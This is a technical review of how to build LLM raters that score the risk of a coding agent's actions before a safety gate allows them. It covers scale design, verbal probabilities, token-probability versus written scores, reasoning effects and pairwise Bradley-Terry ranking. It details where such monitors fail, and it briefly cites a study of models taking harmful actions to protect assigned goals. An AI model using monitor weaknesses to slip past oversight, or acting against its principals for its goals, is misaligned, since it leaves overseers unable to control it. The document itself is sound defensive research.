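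Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, especially to negative numbers. A sentiment scale can run from −5 for a bitter review to +5 for a glowing one because sentiment has two opposite ends. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it is unclear what −5 would mean. Negative numbers also affect people's ratings. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10. Harm, like toxicity, runs from none to a lot, so a risk scale should start at 0 or 1.

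The direction of a numeric scale also affects ratings. The rubric that Tang and colleagues reproduce gives 3 to the safest conduct and 0 to the most dangerous. If raters followed only the descriptions, reversing the numbers would make no difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by changing "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and converting the new scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting them from 6). They also ran the original version twice, because judges change some scores on a rerun even at temperature zero.

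When scoring summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores in the rerun but only 80.8% after the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2% in the rerun and 81.9% after the reversal. The two models had similar agreement after the reversal, but it had fallen by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. Across 35 combinations of seven judges and five sets of test items, the reversal lowered agreement in 34, and by more than 2 points in 30. The largest drop, 33 points, occurred on the only ten-point scale. In a test set that covers several abilities, safety was the second most affected.

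Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each item in both directions and averaging the two scores. This improved item-level agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though never by more than 0.04 in rank correlation. Some of the gain may come simply from averaging two ratings instead of using one. Scoring twice also doubles the cost. A developer who can't afford that can at least make high numbers mean danger throughout the prompt, so the rater doesn't have to switch direction between questions.

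### Names and order of the levels

Renaming the levels or listing them in another order also changes scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that are now at least a generation old. Each prompt described all five levels of a 1 to 5 scale, and the researchers changed only how the prompt presented them. For three of the models, the table gives the share of scores on 2,780 answers that changed.

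| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A in place of numbers | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals in place of numbers | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |

These figures are upper estimates of the effect, because the study doesn't subtract the scores that would have changed on an identical rerun. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, 2% to 36% of scores changed on an identical rerun, depending on the judge and the task. Most changes were also small. With the levels in descending order, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 levels, or about 1.2 levels among the scores that changed. However, a change of one level is enough to move an action across a threshold.

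Checking only overall accuracy would miss this instability. When the order was reversed, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose only slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584, but almost a quarter of the individual scores changed. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional prompts, such as descending order or letter grades. That seems too general, since in their results Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o and mostly hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the list of levels as a multiple-choice question and finds that judges favour certain positions in the list, which differ between models. Its method is to rate an item several times, with each level appearing equally often in each position.

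### What "unlikely" and "high risk" mean

Words avoid the favourite numbers, but readers disagree about what they mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human readers and arrives at these averages:

| Phrase | Average human reading |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 12% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Probable | 68% |
| Highly probable | 90% |

People vary widely around these averages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, and a higher probability for the more severe of two equally common events. "Unlikely" may therefore mean a higher chance when it describes the loss of a customer table than when it describes a failed build,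 and a threshold set on the word would again mix likelihood with severity.

Language models learned phrases such as "likely" from human writing. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models converted these phrases into numbers much as people do, except that a model's existing beliefs about the statement distorted the result. So a model that considers force-pushing harmless might read "likely to overwrite work" as a lower probability than the writer intended.

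"High risk" is even vaguer than "unlikely" because it depends on severity as well as probability, so no percentage would show whether a model had understood it correctly.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how language models put numerical probabilities into words. They gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, presented as another system's output, and asked them to choose the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each set centred on one of ten values from 5% to 95% and was described as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, bets, restaurants or the northern lights. They repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten temperature settings.

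The study measures consistency as the share of pairs among the ten repetitions in which the model chose the same phrase. To measure calibration, the researchers take every pair of cases for which the model chose different phrases and award 1 point if the stronger phrase went with the higher probability, 0.5 if the probabilities were equal, and 0 if the order was wrong. They divide the total by the maximum possible and multiply the result by log(k) / log(7), where k is the number of phrases the model used at least once. The score therefore rewards ordering cases correctly and using more of the phrases, which makes it closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration in the usual sense.

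| Model | Consistency | Calibration, as the study defines it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B nearly always repeated its phrase, but the phrases had little relation to the probabilities. A model that used only two of the seven phrases and ignored the probabilities would also score 0.18 (0.5 × log(2) / log(7)). With five phrases instead of seven, DeepSeek-R1-7B's score rose to 0.39 and GPT-5.4's fell to 0.79.

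The title describes most of the nine models, but most of the nine are small. GPT-5.4 did very well at choosing one phrase for each probability. Its choices were on average only 8 percentage points from the middle of the range that experts assign to the phrase. It did poorly at describing how uncertain the estimates were, scoring 0.37. That score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the distribution, so the original measure explains part of the low score.

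The models in this study received the probabilities, while a model rating actions has to estimate them. GPT-5.4's result therefore suggests that a strong model can put a known probability into words, but the study didn't test whether it can estimate the risk of a force-push. For a gate, asking for a percentage is simpler. If users prefer words, the harness can translate the percentage with a fixed table, so that "unlikely" always means the same range.

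### Five levels with observable consequences

A vague prompt might read "Rate the risk of this action from 1 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk)". It doesn't explain what separates a 4 from a 5, and nobody could look at a log afterwards and establish that an action had been a 4. The following five levels describe what a developer could find within 30 days of the action:

1. Nothing has changed on any system.
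2. Something has changed, but the agent can restore it within ten minutes, and nobody has lost work.
3. The user has to repair something by hand, but everything is recoverable and nobody else has lost work.
4. Other people have lost working time or access to a service, but all data are recoverable.
5. Somebody has permanently lost data or money, or outsiders have obtained private information.

The rater gives the most likely level and, separately, the percentage chance that the outcome will be level 4 or 5. It also names any missing fact that would change its answer. The percentages below are the invented harm rates from the earlier comparison of three raters, assuming harm there meant level 4 or 5.

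| Action | Most probable level | Chance of level 4 or 5 | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a directory | 1 | 0% | None |
| Deleting a build folder | 2 | 1% | The folder holds the only copy of a report |
| Installing a package | 2 | 4% | The package is known to steal passwords |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | 2 | 25% | Nobody else uses the branch |
| Dropping a production table | 5 | 90% | A tested backup exists, which would make it level 4 |

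Three of the five actions still share level 2, so clear descriptions don't remove crowding. The percentage separates them, and a gate could send every action with a chance of 20% or more for review. The levels also don't distinguish a lost report from a lost customer database, since both are level 5. A team that needs to tell them apart should also ask for an estimated loss in money.

There is little direct evidence that level descriptions make ratings more stable or accurate. Jo and colleagues found that rubrics did not make scores less sensitive to the scale, but their rubrics listed aspects of a text to score, such as parts of toxicity, and didn't describe the points on the scale. All their prompts, with or without a rubric, already defined the scale's low end, middle and high end. The judges that Li, Dou and colleagues tested had a description for every level, and their scores still changed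 when the order or the labels changed, so descriptions don't eliminate a model's biases in how it uses numbers.

Some evidence supports using levels that somebody can check. In the reversal tests by Kim and colleagues, six of seven judges were most consistent when rating whether a summary's claims matched the source article, and least consistent on coherence or relevance, which call for an overall impression. Kim and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that checkable criteria make ratings more consistent. Their safety results count against it, because the safety criteria were fairly explicit and the scores were still among the most affected by reversal.

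## Reading the score from token probabilities or from the written answer

When a model writes "3" as its risk rating, it has also computed a probability for every other token it could have written, such as "2" or "8". A verbalized score uses only the written number, while a token-probability score also uses the probabilities of the alternatives, so ratings cluster less on a few levels. But these probabilities aren't always available, and they can be misleading. Most of the evidence again comes from models that answered questions or graded texts, not from ratings of actions.

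### Three ways to get a number

Reading the written number is the simplest method. The rater answers the prompt, and the harness finds the number in the text. This works with any model.

A developer can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a force-push will make a colleague repair the branch within seven days, and read the probabilities at the point where the answer begins. Several tokens can mean yes ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds them up and divides by the total for both answers:

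P(yes) = Σ p(yes tokens) / (Σ p(yes tokens) + Σ p(no tokens))

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.20, "yes" 0.05, all forms of "no" together 0.65, and unrelated tokens the remaining 0.10. The normalized probability of a yes answer is 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28. A harness that counts only "Yes" would record 0.20.

For a rating scale, the usual token-probability score is the expected value, in which each rating k counts in proportion to its probability:

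E = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose a rater scoring the risk of a force-push assigns a probability of 0.30 to a rating of 2, 0.45 to 3 and 0.25 to 8. The most likely rating is 3, and the expected value is 0.60 + 1.35 + 2.00 = 3.95. If actions that score below 5 are allowed to run, the force-push runs under either score. But the probabilities are split between low and high ratings, perhaps because it is unclear whether the branch is abandoned, and there is a 25% chance that the rater would have written 8.

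*TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the expected value because taking the most likely rating discards the rest of the distribution. The expected value also discards much of it. The force-push averages 3.95, but so does an action with a probability of 0.05 on 3 and 0.95 on 4, where the rating is nearly certain. A gate can distinguish the two by adding up the probability of all ratings at or above the threshold, which is 25% for the force-push and zero for the other action.

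That 25% is the chance that the model writes an 8, not the chance that the force-push does harm. Similarly, P(yes) is the chance that the model answers "yes", even though it looks like a forecast. Checking whether either number matches the rate of harm requires data on outcomes.

### Where the methods came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability the model gave each letter. They called the probability of (A) P(True). They used lettered options because a free answer can be worded in many ways. If a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", neither probability measures its confidence in the answer. Their largest model was well calibrated on answers taken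 from existing tests, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. It did worse on answers it had written itself. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

Those models had learned only to predict text. Developers train most commercial models further on people's preferences, which concentrates probability on the answers that earn the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that a preference-trained model looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86%. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the actions, so it can't help a rater that ranks the wrong actions highest. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing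 the temperature couldn't fix.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked preference-trained models to write down their confidence as a probability instead. They measured expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On science questions, ChatGPT's error was 0.256 when they used the probability of its answer as its confidence, 0.234 when it wrote its confidence, and 0.065 when it wrote four guesses with a probability for each. On trivia, the errors were 0.140, 0.068 and 0.054.

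This experiment is too limited to justify ignoring token probabilities, though people sometimes cite it for that. Most of the models' interfaces didn't provide the probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how often each one appeared. Written confidence also wasn't always better. On the science questions, Claude 1 had an error of 0.216 from its sampled answers and 0.265 from a single written confidence, and Llama 2 improved less consistently than the GPT models.

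The expected value became popular with G-Eval, a method for grading summaries and chatbot replies (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). The researchers weighted the possible ratings by their probabilities because the models' ratings clustered on a few whole numbers. This raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. OpenAI did not expose GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 ratings per summary and used their frequencies instead.

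### What newer comparisons found

Later work mostly supports using the whole distribution. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and three smaller models judge pairs of chatbot answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 9, and checked whether the models' ratings favoured the answer that people preferred. The mean of the distribution beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored each answer separately and without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the benchmark's safety questions, the gains were smaller, at 1.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

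Most of the improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings were equal for 17% of the pairs, and in those cases comparing the means still gave the right answer 72% of the time. Using 99 levels instead of 9 didn't solve this, since the most likely ratings still tied in 20% of pairs.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a cautious version of the mean, which lowers an answer's score according to how far its possible ratings spread below the average. For a risk rating the dangerous side is above the average, so the equivalent would be

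cautious score = E + √( Σ p(k) × max(k − E, 0)² )

With a threshold of 5, the split force-push then scores 3.95 + 2.03 = 5.98 and goes to review, while the action that was almost certainly a 4 scores 4.00 and runs. In their tests, caution added only 0.4 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. It may help more in a gate, where an occasional 8 matters, but they didn't test that.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise report that scores computed from the distribution usually outperform the single decoded score. They also combined the distributions of several judges, using weights that varied by example. This improved rank correlation over the best single local judge in 12 of 16 settings, by 0.04 on average.

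In the closest study to action ratings, *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to classify texts as safe or unsafe and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They set each threshold so that at most 1% of the safe texts were wrongly flagged, and measured the share of unsafe texts the model still caught.

| Score | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
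|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

With false alarms limited to 1% of safe texts, the written confidence without reasoning caught no unsafe texts on five of the nine datasets. The two scores ranked the texts similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so the model could still tell safe texts from unsafe ones. But too many texts shared the same written value. If more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest value with the unsafe ones, any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe text breaks the 1% limit. A coding agent takes many harmless actions, so a gate has to catch unsafe ones under a similarly strict limit if people are to keep reading its warnings.

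*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows that written confidence scores are much coarser than scores computed from token probabilities. Qwen3-32B wrote only 8 to 12 different confidence values on each of four text-classification tasks, while weighting the digits by their probabilities produced at least 630. On a sentiment task, reaching 98% accuracy on the accepted answers meant rejecting 39.7% of all answers with the written confidence and 28.1% with the weighted version. But expected calibration error hardly changed, going from 0.235 to 0.234.

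Token probabilities can even be less well calibrated than written ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that one answer was better than another, over 490 pairs. The written probabilities were off by 0.12 on average across bins, and the token probabilities by 0.27. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the lowest bin, they implied a 3% chance that the answer was better, but it was better 31% of the time. Chegini and colleagues tested discrimination at a strict threshold, not calibration, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

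Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers read the token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its written confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. A correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question, and 76% of the time after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Written confidence scored 70% on the same measure, regardless of the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which score was better. A developer should therefore read the probabilities after the exact prompt that the rater answers, and treat a rater with a changed prompt as a new one.

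The two kinds of score also aren't interchangeable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence the model then wrote. The two scores agreed much more closely in the safety study, probably because both follow the same verdict of safe or unsafe. In either case, a team that switches from written ratings to token probabilities needs to choose its threshold again.

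### Written reasoning settles the answer early

Many raters explain their rating before giving a number, and current models often reason at length by default. The probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning as well as the action. If the rater has just written that nobody else uses the branch, the probability of a 3 may be 0.98, because any other number would contradict that statement. The uncertainty was about whether anybody else uses the branch, and the model resolved it, rightly or wrongly, before it gave the score.

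Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of the ratings when the model did and did not write a short explanation first. GPT-4o's standard deviation when scoring single answers was about 0.8 levels on the 1 to 9 scale without the explanation and 0.3 with it. For methods that used scores, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, they tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

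Chegini and colleagues tracked the change by cutting the reasoning off after each token and asking for the verdict. For one harmless text, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability rose steadily. A version of Llama-3-8B they had fine-tuned for safety classification caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the 1% false-alarm limit without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate overall, but they made their remaining mistakes with near certainty, so no threshold could filter those mistakes out.

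Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped somewhat, raising QwQ-32B's catch rate with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning did better still in some cases. In a related test of whether answers about Covid research matched their sources, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the average. So reasoning can help at strict thresholds, and one would expect it to help in this test because the model has to compare an answer with a document. Deciding whether `python script.py` is safe after reading the script seems more like this task than like spotting a toxic comment.

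Sampling several separate pieces of reasoning, or traces, recovers some of the lost spread. If r₁ to rₙ are n traces for the same action, the estimate is

p(k) ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(k | action, rᵢ)

Suppose three of four traces are based on the assumption that the branch is abandoned and lead to a 3 with near certainty, while the fourth mentions a colleague's recent commits and leads to an 8 with near certainty. The probabilities from any single trace show almost no uncertainty, but their average across the four puts about 25% on 8. Even four traces may be too few, because if one trace in four leads to an 8 in the long run, a set of four will include no 8s 32% of the time.

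The score also depends on how the harness combines the traces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that finds the most common answer among several traces and averages the written confidence of only the traces that gave it. This is sensible for a quiz question, but in a gate it would discard the one trace that accounted for the colleague's commits.

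### Split numbers and hidden probabilities

The expected value is easy to compute only when every rating is a single token, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. If a model splits 10 into "1" and "0", the highest rating on a 1 to 10 scale starts with the same token as the lowest. A harness that reads only the first token would then count some of the most dangerous actions as the safest. A scale from 1 to 9, or the letters A to E, avoids this.

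*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the exact probability of a longer answer as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If "9" has a probability of 0.8 and "5" then has 0.9, "95" has 0.72. An exact expected value needs this calculation for every possible number, but an interface usually reports the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit that the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore treat the two digits as independent and add their expected values. They consider this reasonable because the tens digit has the most effect on the score. The approximation would be poor for a model that splits its probability between 9 and 90.

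*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses only the first digit after the decimal point. The harness starts the model's answer with "0.", reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow, and assigns each digit the middle of its range, so 0 counts as 0.05 and 9 as 0.95. The lowest possible score is therefore 5%. This hardly matters for exam questions, but if harm follows one action in several hundred, as in Meta's incident data, every accurate estimate would be recorded as that minimum.

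Some models treat whole numbers up to 100 as single tokens. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this to compute an expected score from the token probabilities when GPT-4o grades other models' answers from 0 to 100. But commercial interfaces may return only the most likely tokens, and *Auditing the Judge* reports a limit of 20. Twenty tokens can't cover all 101 ratings, so the harness has to rescale the probabilities it receives and loses the rest, including any small probability of a very high rating.

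Other interfaces return no probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among them, although the grading with GPT-4o shows that at least one OpenAI model does return probabilities. Access depends on the model and can change with a new version, so a developer has to check whether the model used as the rater provides them.

### Matching the method to the rater

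A team that runs its own open-weight rater can store every p(k) and compute the mean, the chance of a high rating or the cautious score from a single request. For actions that the rater can judge from the command and its immediate context, the evidence favours a scale on which each level is a single token, with no reasoning before the rating. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, weighting the possible digits in one answer by their probabilities worked about as well as averaging four sampled answers and took a quarter of the compute. If the interface returns only the top 20 tokens, a scale with five or nine levels is safer than one with 101.

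A token probability from a preference-trained model is a poor estimate of the actual probability of harm. A written percentage may be closer, particularly if the rater also considers other possible outcomes, as ChatGPT did when it listed four guesses. For an action, the rater could write a probability for each of the five harm levels. No study here tested that on tool calls, and the team would need to check both kinds of score against actual outcomes.

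Sampling several ratings is the only way to see a split judgment when the token probabilities are hidden or when the model must reason before rating, for instance because it has to read a script. Sampling multiplies the compute needed, so a team could reserve it for actions such as force-pushes and dropped tables, where a single rating may hide the possibility of serious loss.

The ratings of an agent that labels its own actions, as in OpenHands, are harder to improve with token probabilities. The agent's host might expose the probabilities of LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH at no extra cost. But the model writes the label after the command, and often after its reasons for the command, so the probabilities are likely to be as concentrated on one label as those of any rater that has just reasoned its way to an answer.

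## Rating actions singly or comparing them in pairs

In all the ratings so far, the rater sees one action and places it on a scale. A developer can instead show the rater two actions and ask which is riskier. Researchers call the first method pointwise and the second pairwise. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of favourite numbers, and people often find them easier than picking a score. But a gate has to allow or block one action at a time, and knowing that an action is riskier than another doesn't settle whether it should run. Nearly all the studies that compare the two methods used texts rather than actions.

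### From comparisons to a scale

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, bring together the many separate arguments that lead to it. The model gives each action i a score s_i, and the probability that the rater picks i over j as the riskier action is

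P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose a rater compares every pair of the five example actions 100 times, so each action appears in 400 comparisons. The counts below are invented, and the scores come from fitting the model to them.

| Action | Times judged riskier, out of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a directory | 7 | −4.0 |
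| Deleting a build folder | 131 | −1.0 |
| Installing a package | 192 | 0.0 |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | 286 | 1.5 |
| Dropping a production table | 384 | 3.5 |

The force-push scores 2.5 higher than the build folder, so the model predicts that the rater will call it riskier 92% of the time. In the invented data, the rater did so in 92 of 100 comparisons between the two.

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which uses the model to rank research proposals, describes how to do the fitting. Each action has a strength, equal to exp(s), and all strengths start out equal. The program then replaces each strength with

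wins / Σ (comparisons with j / (own strength + strength of j)), summing over all opponents j,

and a tie counts as half a win for each side. If every strength starts at 1, the sum is 4 × 100/2 = 200 for every action, so the directory listing moves to 7/200 = 0.035 and the production table to 384/200 = 1.92. Further rounds spread the strengths out until they stop changing, at 0.018, 0.37, 1, 4.5 and 33 (or any common multiple of these). Their natural logarithms are the scores in the table.

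Counting wins would have produced the same order here, because every action was compared with the same others. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when the rater compares only some of the pairs, since beating a dangerous action then counts for more than beating a harmless one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which the two methods performed almost identically on complete data and Bradley-Terry did slightly better on partial data.

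The fitting fails if the rater is too consistent, because an action that never wins gets a strength of zero and a score of minus infinity. This would happen to the directory listing at a temperature near zero. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of the answer tokens in place of whole wins, so a 98% preference counts as 0.98 of a win. With either way of counting wins, the gap between two scores measures how reliably the rater tells the actions apart, not how much more harm one of them does.

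Comparing every pair of actions also takes many more queries than rating each action singly. Twenty actions make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the first or second position, takes 380 queries. Rating the same actions singly takes 20. For 1,000 actions, comparing pairs takes 999,000 queries and rating singly takes 1,000.

Sorting reduces the number of comparisons needed. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, a sorting program assumes that A is above C and skips that comparison. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a method called PairS on this idea, which would need roughly 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. For large collections, they first rank a small anchor set, then place each new item by binary search, starting with the middle of the set and halving the range each time. With 15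 ranked actions, a new one needs only four comparisons. But a wrong answer in the first comparison puts the action in the wrong half, and later comparisons can't correct the error.

### Why a threshold needs reference actions

Every probability in the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores. If a developer adds 5 to all the scores in the table, the force-push still scores 2.5 above the build folder and every prediction stays the same. No number of comparisons can therefore determine where zero lies. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains, the fit needs one extra constraint, and the usual choice is to make the scores add up to zero.

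With that choice, an action's score depends on the other actions in the set. Suppose an agent is considering the force-push, dropping the production table, and two worse actions that would score 4 and 5 on the scale above. The four scores average 3.5, so centring them moves the force-push from 1.5 to −2.0. A gate with a threshold of 0 would stop the force-push in the first set and allow it in the second. Some action also always ranks as safest, even when all of them destroy data.

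The closest study to rating actions, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), fits Bradley-Terry scores to a model's comparisons of 18 harmful actions and four reference outcomes, which make 231 pairs. The scores predicted the direction of 96.0% of comparisons withheld from the fit, and reversing the order of the options hardly changed the ranking. The model's severity judgments therefore form a stable scale, but the positions of the reference outcomes also come from the model's own comparisons, so this scale, too, is not tied to observed harm.

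*UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes some errors more than others, makes up for the missing zero point by fixing the median. It converts Bradley-Terry scores into costs with a median of 2, and these range from 0.07 to 104.7. The comparisons determine the ratio of the largest cost to the smallest, about 1,480, but the median is chosen. This is enough for a benchmark that only needs a common unit, but setting a gate's threshold requires an estimate of how often the actions it allows hurt people.

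Reference actions, whose harm rates the developer already knows, provide that connection. The rater compares new actions with them. Suppose the references are the package installation at 4% and the force-push at 25%, and the new action is `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work. A score of 0.8 places it between the two. If review starts at 20%, however, that range doesn't show whether the action needs review, and converting the score to a percentage requires a fitted mapping. It is simpler to choose references just below and just above the threshold, for example at 15% and 25%.

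References can also show when a rater ranks actions in the wrong order. Rater A from the opening example would rank the build folder as riskier than the force-push, even though their known harm rates are 1% and 25% respectively.

Measuring those harm rates takes the most work. With n observed outcomes and a harm rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For margins of five percentage points, the reference at 15% needs about 200 outcomes and the one at 25% about 290, and the two intervals would still meet at 20%. Roughly 100 of those 490 actions would do harm, so a team would want to get the outcomes from a sandbox or from past incidents. The description shown to the rater must also match the actions used to measure the rate. For example, a 25% rate for force-pushes in general averages over busy and abandoned branches, so it is the wrong reference if the prompt describes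 a branch that four colleagues pushed to this morning.

### Agreement with people

Early evidence for comparing in pairs came from small models that were bad at giving scores. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) had open models judge news summaries and measured the rank correlation between the models' judgments and human ratings. FlanT5-3B, which has three billion parameters, reached between 0.04 and 0.20 when it scored summaries singly, depending on the quality it was judging. When they compared summaries in pairs, most models of that size or larger reached 0.30 to 0.50. ChatGPT, a far larger model, reached 0.38 to 0.45 even with single scores.

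PairS extended the result to a stronger model. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo's correlation with people was 0.54 to 0.60 with single scores and 0.60 to 0.67 with PairS. Liu and colleagues argue that models and people differ less in their standards when they compare than when they score. They also report, however, that GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with comparisons (0.45) than with scores (0.49) when judging whether a summary stuck to the facts of its article. People had given 86.7% of those summaries the top mark, so most pairs had no difference to find. The same is probably true of pairs of a coding agent's actions, since most of those actions are harmless.

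Newer evidence suggests that much of the benefit of direct comparison comes from breaking ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and the comparisons tied in 3.9%. Choosing an answer by score captured 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while choosing by comparison captured 61.2%. When the scores tied but the reference labels ranked one answer higher, the comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

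This is a large gain, but it was measured against a written score that took only about 20 different values. The study didn't test comparisons against the mean of the token probabilities, which also breaks most ties. When there were four answers to choose from and the researchers counted every token, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring each answer, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

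### Irrelevant features and forced choices

A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two items, including things that shouldn't count. Jeong, Park and colleagues tested this in *The Comparative Trap* (2024) with two sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more polished but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

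| Judge | MT-Bench, singly | MT-Bench, in pairs | Adversarial, singly | Adversarial, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparisons did better than single scores on the ordinary answers and worse on the deceptive ones, although GPT-4o's gap on the deceptive answers was under two percentage points. The single scores on MT-Bench were plain written numbers, while those on the adversarial set used token probabilities, so some of the advantage of comparisons on MT-Bench may again come from breaking ties.

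Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge preferred. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer separately and then compare the two using both analyses. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%.

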